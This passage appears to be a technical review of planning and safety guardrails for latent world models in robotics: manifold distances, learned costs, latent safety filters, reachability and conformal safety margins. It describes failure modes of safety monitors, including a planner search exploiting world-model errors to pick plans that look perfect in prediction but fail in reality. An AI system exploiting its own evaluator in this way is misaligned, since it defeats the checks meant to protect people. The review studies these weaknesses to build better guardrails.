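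*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) argues that something like this happens in LeWorldModel. The paper proposes that the latent states lie near a *manifold*, a curved surface of few dimensions inside the larger latent space. When the researchers mapped the cost for every position in TwoRoom, they found a low-cost region around the goal, as expected, but also others far from it. In every failed episode, the dot got stuck far from the goal. Methods that rely only on each state's near neighbours recovered the layout of the two rooms from the embeddings, while methods that preserve straight-line distances folded the layout onto itself.

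A second explanation, which could hold even without curvature, is that the other latent directions dilute the effect of the dot's position on the distance. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the *metric leverage* of a latent direction as its average contribution to the squared distance between two random states. This equals 2λ, where λ is the variance along that direction. SIGReg pushes all the variances towards the same value. If the dot's position occupies two of 192 directions with equal variance, it contributes only about 1 per cent of the squared distance on average.

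Their analysis also shows that a weak correlation between latent distance and true distance doesn't rule out an accurate readout. Suppose the other 190 directions vary independently of position. The formula in their proof then gives a correlation of 1/√(1 + 190/2) ≈ 0.10 between squared latent distance and squared true distance. A linear readout would still recover the position exactly, because it can ignore those directions, while the distance includes them all. Real embeddings are less extreme, presumably because many of the other directions also change as the dot moves. Hu and colleagues measured rank correlations between 0.00 and 0.52 for LeWorldModel on five tasks.

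Even a cost that measured physical distance perfectly would have a third problem, because useful actions sometimes increase the distance. For example, a gripper may have to move around an object before grasping it. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the learned model with the simulator, so every prediction was exact, and scored plans by the true distance of the hand and objects from their targets. The planner looked five steps ahead. It succeeded in 92 per cent of trials when targets were five steps away and 41 per cent when they were twenty steps away. The learned model reached 40 per cent at twenty steps, so better prediction would hardly have helped at that distance.

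One remedy is to supply intermediate goals. In the same study, planning towards distant goals with regular replanning succeeded in 30 per cent of episodes, compared with 76 per cent when the planner received nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration. V-JEPA 2-AC also received subgoals when it had to pick up an object and put it somewhere else. The researchers gave it pictures of the object in the gripper, near its destination and in its final position, which specified much of the route as well as the goal. They also fixed in advance how many steps to spend on each picture. The robot succeeded in 80 per cent of trials with a cup and 65 per cent with a box.

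### Measuring distance differently

You and colleagues keep the trained model and measure distance along the manifold. Their Neighborhood Graph Cost works in four steps:

1. Encode a random sample of training images and treat each latent state as a point in a graph.
2. Connect two points if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours, and give the connection a length equal to their straight-line distance.
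3. Attach the goal and each imagined final state to their four nearest points in the graph.
4. Use the length of the shortest path between them as the cost, or the straight-line distance if they are already close neighbours.

In the circle example, this cost would follow the arc and put the far end at a distance of about 4.71 instead of 1.41. On the most distant goals in TwoRoom, the cost raised success from 27 to 95 per cent, and on Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, from 81 to 100 per cent. Gains were smaller on tasks that involve pushing or lifting objects, with success rising from 35 to 51 per cent for moving a cube and from 13 to 28 per cent for pushing a T-shaped block.

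The control experiments support attributing these gains to the paths. A version that attached states to the same graph but used straight-line distances between its points reached only 41 per cent of the distant TwoRoom goals. Giving the original cost four times as many candidate plans added at most 3.2 percentage points on any task. In a smaller test with exact predictions from the simulator, planning with the graph cost reached every distant TwoRoom goal, while planning with the original cost reached 19 per cent.

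The method still relies on the encoder to determine which states are neighbours. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, but only the second can lift the cube. If the encoder places the two states next to each other, a path through the graph can pass between them at almost no cost. This weakness is worrying for safety because a gripper near a hand can also look almost the same as one pressing on it.

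Jang and Ryoo (2026), in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, address dilution instead. They fit a linear rule for how latent states change over time and keep only the directions that the rule predicts well. This raised success by up to 54.7 percentage points on navigation tasks but brought little benefit elsewhere, and the block-pushing task needed all the directions. Evidently, the predictable directions aren't always the ones relevant to the task, since a person's hand can matter more than a tablecloth even though it is much harder to predict.

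A cost can instead be trained on experience to measure progress towards the goal. Mylonas and Spyropoulos add a small adapter network that transforms both the imagined state and the goal before the planner compares them. They start the agent close to the goal, where the original distance works, and record which attempts succeed. The adapter learns to give later states on successful routes a lower cost than earlier ones. They then repeat the process from further away. Success rose from 54 to 98 per cent in the two-room task and from 82 to 96 per cent in a maze. When they moved the wall and the door without retraining the adapter, its cost still ranked 86 per cent of position pairs correctly, compared with 72 per cent for the original distance. The method needs a signal for when an attempt has succeeded, and covering enough starting positions becomes harder as tasks grow more complicated.

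*Time-to-Goal* (2026) also trains a cost from the order of states in recorded trajectories. It finds that planning depends on which imagined states the cost applies to. Applying the cost mainly to the last few states lets the planner take detours that temporarily look worse.

### Retraining the representation

The alternative is to change the encoder so that ordinary distance works better. Hu and colleagues do this with a training method called SCALE. They choose the variables that matter for a task, such as an object's position and orientation, and read their true values from the simulator during training. An additional training term rewards the encoder for placing states further apart in latent space when they differ more in these variables. Planning still needs only images.

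SCALE improved average success on all five tasks, by between 2.5 and 10.2 points with one of the two search methods tested. The most informative comparison is with a model that received the same state information but only had to make it decodable. In TwoRoom, the original model succeeded in 82.5 per cent of trials, the decodable version in 83.3 per cent and SCALE in 92.7 per cent. On the block-pushing task, however, the decodable version did slightly better than SCALE.

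In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) returned the simulator to the moment when LeWorldModel had made a bad decision, then tried other plans from the same search. In one case, the chosen plan left a cube 10.00 cm from its goal, while an alternative brought it within 1.49 cm and succeeded. When they encoded the real outcomes of both plans, the failure had a cost of 207 and the success a cost of 345, so the planner would have preferred the failure even with a perfect predictor.

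In a second case, the encoder ranked the real outcomes correctly, with a cost of 227 for the failed plan and 81 for the successful one. But the costs of the predicted outcomes were 3 and 55. The search had found a plan whose predicted outcome was almost perfect and whose real outcome was poor. Byrnes expects a strong search to exploit this kind of error. In a third case, changing only the appearance of the images, and not the positions of the robot, cube or goal, made the robot fail. Restoring the original appearance for the first planning decision was enough to make it succeed. Zeng and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each fault is.

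The PhyLatent paper reports a separate test on the cube task. The test compared a reference state with two others, one physically close to it and one far away, to see which was closer in a normalised version of the latent space. LeWorldModel got the order wrong 46 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The PhyLatent training method uses physical state information and several other terms to make the embeddings less sensitive to appearance and more sensitive to physical differences. It cut the error rate to 33 per cent and raised planning success from 70 to 82 per cent. Better scores on such tests did not always mean better planning, though. Removing one component of the method reduced the ordering errors further but also lowered planning success.

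Most of these studies include some version of the two-room task:

| Repair | What people supply besides the goal picture | Success on a two-room task |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded position (Singh) | Position labels | 26% → 88% |
| Learned number of steps (Singh) | Recorded episodes | 26% → 98% |
| Graph distance (You and colleagues) | Training images | 27% → 95% |
| Adapter (Mylonas and Spyropoulos) | Starting positions and a success signal | 54% → 98% |
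| SCALE (Hu and colleagues) | A choice of relevant variables and their values | 83% → 93% |
| PhyLatent (Zeng and colleagues) | Physical state values | 83% → 97% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies differ in goal distance and in how the planner searched. The middle column is more useful for grounding. Graphs and recorded episodes can show how states connect without anyone naming variables. For SCALE, by contrast, people have to decide that the cube's position matters and the table's colour does not. Hu and colleagues describe their selection as a simple human prior, which keeps a compact set of static variables and drops velocities. That works for a cube, but a robot that must avoid hurting people would also need velocities, because a faster arm does more harm.

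### What a goal picture leaves out

A goal photograph of a cup on a tray also shows the lighting, the tablecloth and everything else on the table, and nothing in it marks the cup as the part that matters. Suppose the rest of the table is empty in the photograph, but a person's hand is resting there when the robot starts work. The hand is one of the differences between the current state and the goal, so a plan that pushes it out of view may score better than one that leaves it alone. A second photograph with a hand in it would not solve this, because the planner might then try to move the person's hand to the same position. Several photographs with different hands, cloths and lighting could show which features vary freely, but an engineer would still need a rule for combining them.

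A photograph of the goal also contains no information about the route. If the gripper presses on the hand halfway through and then lets go, the final image may look exactly like the photograph. Comparing every imagined state with the goal would not help much, since it would penalise harmless detours too. The learned costs have a related problem. Singh's network gave a higher cost to pairs on opposite sides of the wall because the dot needed extra steps to get around it. A hand does not stop a robot arm in the same way, so a cost that counts steps may be lower for a route through the hand than for one around it.

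Engineers could reverse the method by encoding a picture of an injury and penalising states close to it, but they would need a separate picture for each small neighbourhood of harmful states, or a function that learns what those pictures have in common. Latent distance is most reliable at short range. In Singh's measurements, its correlation with true distance was 0.67 for states within 20 units of each other and below 0.2 for those 20 to 40 units apart. A goal cost can rely on short-range distances because the planner is trying to reach one particular state, but a guardrail has to cover every harmful state, including many that look nothing like the picture.

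## Guardrails trained as classifiers on latent states

When a single image can't define a failure, robotics researchers collect many images, ask people to label the ones that show it, and train a small network to separate those states from the rest. A second computation finds the states from which the robot can no longer avoid failing. The network and this computation form a *latent safety filter*, which checks each action the robot's ordinary controller proposes and replaces the dangerous ones. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) developed the method in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* for hazards that are easy to see but hard to specify, such as sweets falling out of an open bag.

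### From labels to a margin function

The small network is a *margin function*, l(z), which returns one number for each latent state. Negative numbers mark failures, and the *failure set* contains all the states that receive them: F = {z : l(z) < 0}. Training reduces this loss:

loss = average over safe states of max(0, δ − l(z)) + average over failed states of max(0, δ + l(z))

The loss is zero when every safe state scores at least δ and every failed state scores −δ or less. The small positive constant δ stops the network from scoring every state as zero. With δ = 0.5, for example, a score of 0.2 adds 0.3 to the loss if the state is safe and 0.7 if it is a failure.

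Engineers train this network on human judgements and then freeze it, as they do with the score model in Byrnes's reconstruction. These judgements are much easier, though, because raters only have to say whether anything has spilled, which is usually obvious from the image.

### Failures the robot can no longer avoid

A label marks a failure that has already happened, and by the time sweets are lying on the table a guardrail is too late. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory, extends the warning backwards in time. It assigns each state a value:

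V(z) = min{ l(z), maxₐ V(z′) }, where z′ = Pred(z, a)

V(z) is the lowest margin the robot will have from z onwards if it always takes the safest available action. If V(z) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) calls the set of such states the backward reachable tube of F.

A cup with four possible states shows how this works (the margins are invented):

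| State | Margin l | Possible next states | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 3 | Upright, tilted | 3 |
| Tilted | 2 | Upright, toppling | 2 |
| Toppling | 1 | Spilled | −1 |
| Spilled | −1 | Spilled | −1 |

The calculation starts from the bottom row. A spilled cup stays spilled, so its value is −1. Every action from the toppling state leads to a spill, so the value of toppling is min{1, −1} = −1, although nothing has spilled yet. From the tilted state, the robot can either right the cup or push it further, so the value is min{2, max(3, −1)} = 2. The value of the upright cup is min{3, max(3, 2)} = 3.

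Suppose the cup is tilted and the controller proposes to push it. The filter runs the push through the world model, obtains the toppling state and computes a value of −1. It then replaces the push with the highest-value action, which is to right the cup. A filter that checked only the margin would get +1 for the toppling state and allow the push. Unlike a weighted guardrail cost, a negative value also can't be offset by savings in time or effort.

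Nobody can fill in such a table for a latent space with hundreds of dimensions. Nakamura and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train one network that approximates V and another, the *fallback policy*, that picks the safest action. Both learn from trajectories imagined by the world model, so training them doesn't require any more real spills.

To make sure that the equation has a single solution, the researchers add a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

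V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

This makes distant failures count for less. With γ = 0.9, the toppling cup's value is still negative, at −0.8. But if the cup took longer to fall, with a margin of 1 at every step before the spill, its value would be positive seven or more steps before the spill, and the filter would treat the cup as safe even though the spill was unavoidable. With γ = 0.99, this would happen only 69 or more steps before the spill. In practice, the filter intervenes when the value drops below a threshold somewhat above zero, which allows for some of these errors.

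### Tests with a car, blocks and sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle, a problem with a known exact solution. Working from images and the car's heading, the filter separated safe from unsafe states with an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 is perfect. A version that received the car's true position scored 0.987. From 250 starting points where a collision was avoidable, the image-based fallback policy kept the car safe in 240 cases, and the policy given the true position did so in 246. The learned representation therefore worked almost as well as the true position, at least for a clearly visible obstacle and a world model with plenty of varied training data.

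When the researchers left right turns out of the world model's training data, the filter also classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. The set of forbidden states grew even though the obstacle had not moved and the car could still turn right.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over. The controller had already been trained with a penalty for toppling them. The researchers compared their filter with SQRL, a method that estimates the risk of failure. Both used the same world model and failure classifier.

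| Method (50 trials each) | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller with penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, loose threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With SQRL, strict threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The first row shows the weakness of a penalty, since the controller had learned to lift the block even when this knocked another one over. A recording of one failure shows the benefit of reachability most clearly. The classifier marked only the last image, at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Still, the filtered robot toppled a block in one trial out of five.

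The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The researchers recorded 1,300 trajectories, including 150 in which they picked up the bag and spilled sweets, and labelled the visible failures by hand. A poorly trained controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, it spilled only one sweet. The filter did not interfere with a well-trained controller.

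The guardrail also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder represented the new bags much like the old ones, while the world model had not learned how a stiffer bag moves. If so, a guardrail can be able to recognise a spill and still fail because the world model does not predict one.

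### When the imagined future is wrong

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example of such a prediction. Their simulated car had two forbidden zones, and the training data contained no drives into one of them. When the world model predicted a drive into that zone, the imagined car jumped out of it to a safe place. A filter trained on that prediction would learn that driving into the zone is harmless.

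Their own filter, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. Several networks predict the next latent state, and a number u measures how much they disagree. The new margin is

min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. The margin turns negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the disagreement exceeds the threshold ε. The disagreement has to concern the state and the action together, because the predicted state may look perfectly ordinary, as it did after the car's jump. In one driving test, a check on the latent state alone identified 56 per cent of unsafe states, compared with 95 per cent for UNISafe.

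This is a version of the penalty on unfamiliar plans that Byrnes found promising but expected to be crippling. It was moderately limiting in a simulation where a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, the robot failed in 41 per cent of trials without a filter, 30 per cent with the original latent filter and 20 per cent with UNISafe. The share of unfinished trials rose from 1 to 8 per cent. A cruder uncertainty measure, which also counted the task's ordinary randomness, reduced failures to 18 per cent but left 28 per cent of trials unfinished.

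Networks trained on the same recordings can also give the same wrong answer. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) added a slippery patch on which a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed low until the car crashed. The filter of Huriot and colleagues also failed. It adapts its threshold when the value function is inconsistent with its own updated estimates, but here both came from the same mistaken world model, so they were consistent with each other.

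Cao and Bansal compare each prediction with what the encoder produces from the next real image. The distance between the two, eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖, is the prediction error. Recent errors determine the radius r of a ball around the next predicted state, and the filter uses the lowest value anywhere in that ball:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ r

When predictions are accurate, the ball is small and the filter rarely intervenes. On the slippery patch, the prediction error rose sharply, the ball expanded, and the fallback policy steered the car away in time.

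The researchers also tested the method on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded throws that had missed and counted how many each filter rescued. When the world model received its camera images ten steps late, the best rival filter rescued half as many throws as the new method. The results were more mixed in a simulation where an arm had to carry a globe past a vase. With a mismatched world model, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled, while the new method completed the task most often.

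The method can adjust the ball's radius only after it has measured errors. It starts each run with the largest permitted ball, which offers some protection, but a sudden error later could cause harm before the radius has grown. The ball is also defined by straight-line distance in latent space, which was a poor guide to physical distance in the previous section's planning experiments. Some states inside the ball may be physically impossible, as Cao and Bansal acknowledge, and a dangerous state may lie outside it.

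### Filters that prevent the task as well as the harm

Nothing in a classifier's training makes its output change gradually. It can score almost all safe states near +1 and almost all failures near −1, with a sharp drop between them. V then has the same shape, so the filter cannot use it to rank safe actions until the robot is close to failing. At that point the filter switches abruptly to the fallback policy, which may just leave the bag on the table.

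Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, replace the switch with a limit on how fast safety may decline. Their filter, LatentCBF, looks for the action closest to the controller's proposal that satisfies

Q(z, a) ≥ α V(z)

where Q(z, a) is the value after taking action a, and α is below 1. (The full version also subtracts a small safety allowance from both values.) With α = 0.9, an action may reduce the value from 1 to 0.9, the next one to 0.81, and so on. The robot can therefore approach the edge of the safe region, but in smaller and smaller steps.

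This works only if the margin function V slopes gently, so the researchers add a training term that controls its slope along straight lines between safe and failed latent states. In a driving simulation, the term cut the largest jump in the margin between two time steps from 1.2 to 0.17 without reducing the classifier's accuracy. Because V will have to evaluate the ordinary controller's actions, they train it on those as well as on the fallback policy's.

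A theorem in the paper relates the steepness of the two functions:

L_V ≤ L_l × max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }

L_V and L_l are the steepest slopes of V and l, while L_f measures how strongly the system's dynamics amplify small differences. The theorem requires γL_f to be below 1. Under that condition, a gentle margin guarantees a gentle V. The paper goes further and concludes that a smooth V requires a smooth margin, which an upper bound cannot prove, but the robot experiments do support smoothing. Each row of this table covers 60 attempts to lift an open bag of Skittles:

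| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to fallback policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the smoothing term | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

However, smoothing gives the margin function intermediate scores that nobody labelled, since people recorded only whether each image showed a spill. Those scores come from interpolation in latent space, and a state halfway between two embeddings may not be halfway to a spill.

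### Constraints supplied after training

The original method needs new labels, a new classifier and a new V each time the robot must avoid something new. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply an image of the state to avoid. The margin becomes more negative as the current state grows more similar to the encoded image. During training, random images from the world model's dataset serve as the forbidden state, so a single V can handle many constraints.

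In a driving simulation, a filter that compared raw embeddings classified 48 per cent of unsafe states as safe. The researchers then added a *projector*, a small network trained to make similarity reflect the true distance between two car positions. This reduced the error to 8 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for a filter trained on one fixed obstacle. The more flexible filter was therefore almost as accurate, but only because the designers had chosen position as the relevant feature and supplied the positions.

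In a test on a real table, a person steered a robot that swept up small objects, and the projector learned from the objects' pixel coordinates. AnySafe could protect a region between two others that each had a specially trained filter, though neither filter responded to the region between them. The paper assumes that constraint images resemble those the world model has already encountered, so a user could not count on AnySafe to avoid an entirely new kind of accident.

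Language might be a more convenient way to state a constraint. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, use a vision-language model to encode camera images and a written constraint together, then train one value function on the result. Their filters reduced violations and transferred partly to new constraints of familiar kinds. But training still requires a function that determines which states violate the constraint. The researchers assume the user provides this function and test eleven vision-language models as substitutes. With such a substitute, another trained network would determine what the constraint means, instead of human labels.

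### Hazards the latent state leaves out

A margin function cannot respond to something missing from its input. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The filtered robot failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials with an ordinary camera, but lifted it every time with an additional thermal camera.

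A routine accuracy test could have hidden the problem. A linear readout on the ordinary camera's embeddings labelled 87 per cent of states correctly, but mostly because safe states were much more common. Its average accuracy across the two classes was only 63 per cent.

The researchers found a partial remedy that needs the thermal camera only during training. They trained the world model to predict thermal images from ordinary ones. The robot then lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it tended to do so too early and at widely varying temperatures. The world model had apparently learned that lifting prevents overheating, but it still could not measure how hot the wax was.

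An encoder can also discard a hazard that the camera shows clearly. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) demonstrated this with a JEPA-style world model based on work by Leonardo Toso, LeCun and colleagues. The model steers a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and caused a collision in the other. They then compared classifiers trained on three different latent states.

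| Source of the latent state | Pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 0% | 30% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 10% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 86% | 16% | 72% |

The world model's embeddings of the two scenes in a pair were nearly identical, so no classifier could have used them to tell the scenes apart reliably. The separate encoder received the same images, and its embeddings preserved information about the block. With its filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did without one, and the share of episodes ending in a collision fell from 48 to 7 per cent.

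To measure the problem without building special scenes, the researchers group similar latent states and actions into cells and calculate the percentage of safe examples that fall in the same cell as a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse all of these safe examples to reject every dangerous one in the data. With 100 groups of latent states, the figure was 96 to 97 per cent for the ordinary world model and 44 to 46 per cent for the separate encoder.

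This result comes from one maze and one world model, but it is evidence against a design that scores plans in a JEPA's latent space. The separate safety encoder solves the problem by working outside that space. It needs a real image, so it can check the next action but not the states a planner imagines many steps ahead. To score those states, engineers would have to train a second world model on the safety encoder's output.

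### What is fixed, and what the guarantees cover

Once engineers freeze a latent safety filter, its rule of keeping V above the threshold never changes. This meets LeCun's demand that the agent's own learning should not alter a guardrail. But what the rule forbids depends on which images people labelled, how the classifier generalises from them, what information the encoder keeps and which futures the world model predicts. For example, the same rule protected the Skittles but not the M&M's.

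Several of the papers offer statistical guarantees based on *conformal calibration*, which sets a threshold using examples held back from training. For example, Mootz and colleagues ranked 598 dangerous actions by the classifier's danger score and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. If a new dangerous action comes from the same source, the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 2 per cent. This guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, although a poor classifier will usually reject more safe actions.

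But the 2 per cent is an average over all dangers. The filter on the ordinary world model accepted 1.8 per cent of dangerous actions overall, but 15 per cent of those that were dangerous because of the block. A guardrail could meet its target while missing a rare kind of injury at a much higher rate.

| Calibrated quantity | What the guarantee limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between predictions (UNISafe) | False alarms on familiar data | Whether unfamiliar dangers raise an alarm |
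| Similarity to a picture (AnySafe) | Failures that the similarity test misses | Errors in V |
| Danger score of an action (maze study) | Dangerous actions accepted, on average | Particular kinds of danger |
| Prediction error (Cao and Bansal) | How often the error exceeds the ball's radius | Whether V is right inside the ball |

The last of these guarantees is also numerically weak. With the settings from the vase simulation, the formula in the paper allows the error to exceed the radius in a fraction of steps as high as 0.30 + 17/T, where T is the number of steps. For a run of 100 steps, this bound is 47 per cent, and it holds with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The method may do much better than this in practice.

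All four guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration data. A planner undermines this assumption because its search can single out the actions a classifier misjudges. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and leave extending them to a planner's proposals for future work. Cao and Bansal point out that a filter's interventions can also lead the robot into situations absent from the calibration data.

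Even a perfect solution for V would assure only that the robot tries to avoid failure "in its representation of the world", as Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy put it. According to Mootz and colleagues, extending this assurance to the world itself would require the filter to have one safety margin for the world model's prediction errors and another for how much safety can vary between real situations that the encoder maps to the same latent state. Engineers can calculate these margins only if they know the true state of the world, and they would have to recalculate them whenever they retrained the encoder.

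## Guardrails written over decoded physical quantities

Instead of placing a planner's guardrails directly on latent states, engineers can fit readouts that translate those states into positions, angles and distances, then write the limits in those units. For example, a guardrail might require the gap between a car and the nearest obstacle to stay above zero. Singh's decoded-position cost applied the same approach to a goal. Unlike the classifiers trained on latent states, the rule itself is not learned, although its inputs come from learned networks.

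### From an overhead image to an accepted manoeuvre

Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, apply this design to simulated parking. Their system sees a car park from above and has to steer a vehicle into a given space without hitting anything or leaving the permitted area. A tractor with a trailer must also avoid jackknifing, where the two fold together at too sharp an angle. The system handles each candidate plan in five steps:

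1. LeWorldModel, the JEPA from the earlier planning experiments, encodes the last three images and predicts the latent states that the plan would produce. The researchers freeze it after training.
2. A small network turns those imagined states into a path in physical units, measured from the vehicle's present position.
3. A second readout turns the current image into a map that marks each pixel as safe or unsafe. Its training penalises missed obstacles more heavily than false alarms.
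4. The system widens the path into a tube, using a margin that covers errors in the predicted motion.
5. It checks every limit at the worst position inside the tube.

If g(x, O) is the value of a limit for position x and unsafe map O, with negative values for violations, the last step requires

min g(x, O) ≥ 0 over all x in the tube, at every step of the plan.

The system, or *shield*, applies this check to longer and longer portions of the plan. After adding each action, it also checks that the vehicle could still brake to a stop without violating a limit. At the first failure, it discards the rest of the plan and substitutes the last braking manoeuvre that passed. Braking is therefore the fallback, whereas a latent safety filter uses a learned policy.

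The planner averages its better candidates to produce a final plan. Averaging a safe path to the left of a pillar with a safe path to the right may produce a path that hits the pillar, so the shield checks the final plan again.

### How a conformal margin works

The width of the tube comes from *conformal prediction*, the technique behind the calibrated thresholds of the latent filters. Here it turns a model's past errors into a bound on its next one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the standard recipe. Suppose engineers hold back nine drives from training, compare the predicted path with the measured one, and record the largest error in each drive:

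2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 15 cm.

They want a margin that covers the next drive's error at least 80 per cent of the time. With n drives and a tolerated failure rate α, the margin is the error ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here n = 9 and α = 0.2, so the rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth-smallest error is 10 cm. A plan with a predicted gap of 12 cm passes, and one with a gap of 8 cm does not.

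The guarantee holds if the next drive comes from the same process as the other nine, because its error is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The error exceeds 10 cm only if it takes one of the top two places, which happens 20 per cent of the time.

A poor model only widens the margin, but too little data can make the method useless. For 99 per cent coverage, the formula sets the margin to the tenth-smallest of nine errors. No such error exists, so the margin is infinite and no plan passes. That target requires at least 99 drives.

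JEPA-Shield uses 1,000 held-out drives and α = 0.05, so its margin comes from the 951st-smallest score. To score a drive, it divides the error in each coordinate at each step by a scale for that coordinate and step, then takes the largest result. Because the score is a maximum, the 95 per cent coverage applies to the whole path at once. Errors in angle can widen the tube considerably. For example, a 3-degree error moves the far end of a five-metre trailer by about 26 cm.

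### Results in 288 parking trials

The researchers tested the system in three simulated settings, one of them a photorealistic reconstruction of a real car park. Each setting had 96 scenarios, half of them reverse parking. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the vehicle parked without breaking a limit.

| Method | Car | Tractor and trailer | Photorealistic car |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel with a goal picture | 0 | 0 | 1 |
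| Imitation of expert drives (Diffusion Policy) | 9 | 0 | 30 |
| LeWorldModel with a penalty on predicted clearance | 29 | 35 | 57 |
| JEPA-Shield without the shield | 75 | 60 | 84 |
| JEPA-Shield without the conformal margin | 78 | 73 | 98 |
| Full JEPA-Shield | 84 | 82 | 99 |

The full system broke no limits in the 288 trials, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

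Decoding alone did not make the tractor-trailer safe. With the readouts but no shield, it broke a limit in 34 per cent of trials. The version with a clearance penalty broke a limit in 42 per cent, although it also used a decoded physical quantity, a network's prediction of the smallest distance to an obstacle. Most of the improvement in safety came from the strict check. Without the margin, violations returned in two of the three settings. Success also rose with the shield, perhaps because a vehicle that has hit something or jackknifed cannot finish parking.

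### When deployment differs from calibration

The counting argument assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the new case and the calibration cases are equally likely to come in any order. This assumption is doubtful for JEPA-Shield, because the researchers calibrated it on actions recorded from experts and existing controllers, while the planner chooses its own actions. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not hold for all the candidates at once, and that the selected plan must also be exchangeable with the calibration cases.

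The formal guarantee is also narrower than the test results. It covers a single plan executed without replanning, and only at checkpoints 0.2 seconds apart. A vehicle at top speed travels 30 cm between checkpoints. But the system replans at every checkpoint, about 127 times in one 25-second manoeuvre, so an allowance of 5 per cent for each plan gives no useful bound on the whole manoeuvre. The evidence that the system parks safely therefore comes from the 288 trials rather than the theorem.

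People who react to the robot make the problem worse. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), a simulated pedestrian moved away from a car, so changing the car's plan also changed the pedestrian's path. The target was 90 per cent coverage, but coverage fell to nearly zero when the margin was calibrated only once. A pedestrian outside the predicted tube has not necessarily been hit. The researchers met the target by recalibrating after every change of plan and adding a further margin proportional to the size of the change. The final margin was 0.78 units, compared with 0.54 for the fixed calibration.

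The same study found no such collapse among simulated quadcopters. The other quadcopters had trained alongside neighbours that avoided collisions, so changing one quadcopter's plan hardly altered their behaviour.

The additional margin requires a known limit on how strongly others react. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) proves that if deploying a predictor can change the data strongly enough, any method must, in some environments, either miss its coverage target or return a set that excludes nothing. For a robot, a set that excludes nothing would be a tube so wide that no plan passes. JEPA-Shield avoids the issue by assuming that everything around the vehicle stays still.

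### A limit that people can read and test

Conformal margins can also be applied without decoding. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) represents the limit with a classifier on latent states and adds margins for errors in both the classifier and the world model. In one simulated task, a robot arm carrying a cube had to keep its gripper below 9 cm. It did so in 94 per cent of trials with the full method, and in 25 to 31 per cent when the planner had the classifier but no margin for prediction error. A latent reachability filter of the kind Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy developed failed in every trial.

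To teach the classifier this limit, the researchers had to generate and label images of permitted and forbidden positions, then train a network on them. With a readout for height, an engineer could write "height < 9 cm" directly and change it to 8 cm without collecting more images. Anyone could also check the readout with a ruler, whereas a latent danger score has no unit to check it against. Because the rule does not mention latent coordinates, the limit and the physical measurements behind it stay the same if the encoder changes, though engineers have to refit the readout and recalibrate the margin. Applying the limit only requires comparing the readout with a number, while Leventov's text readouts would need another function to recognise harm.

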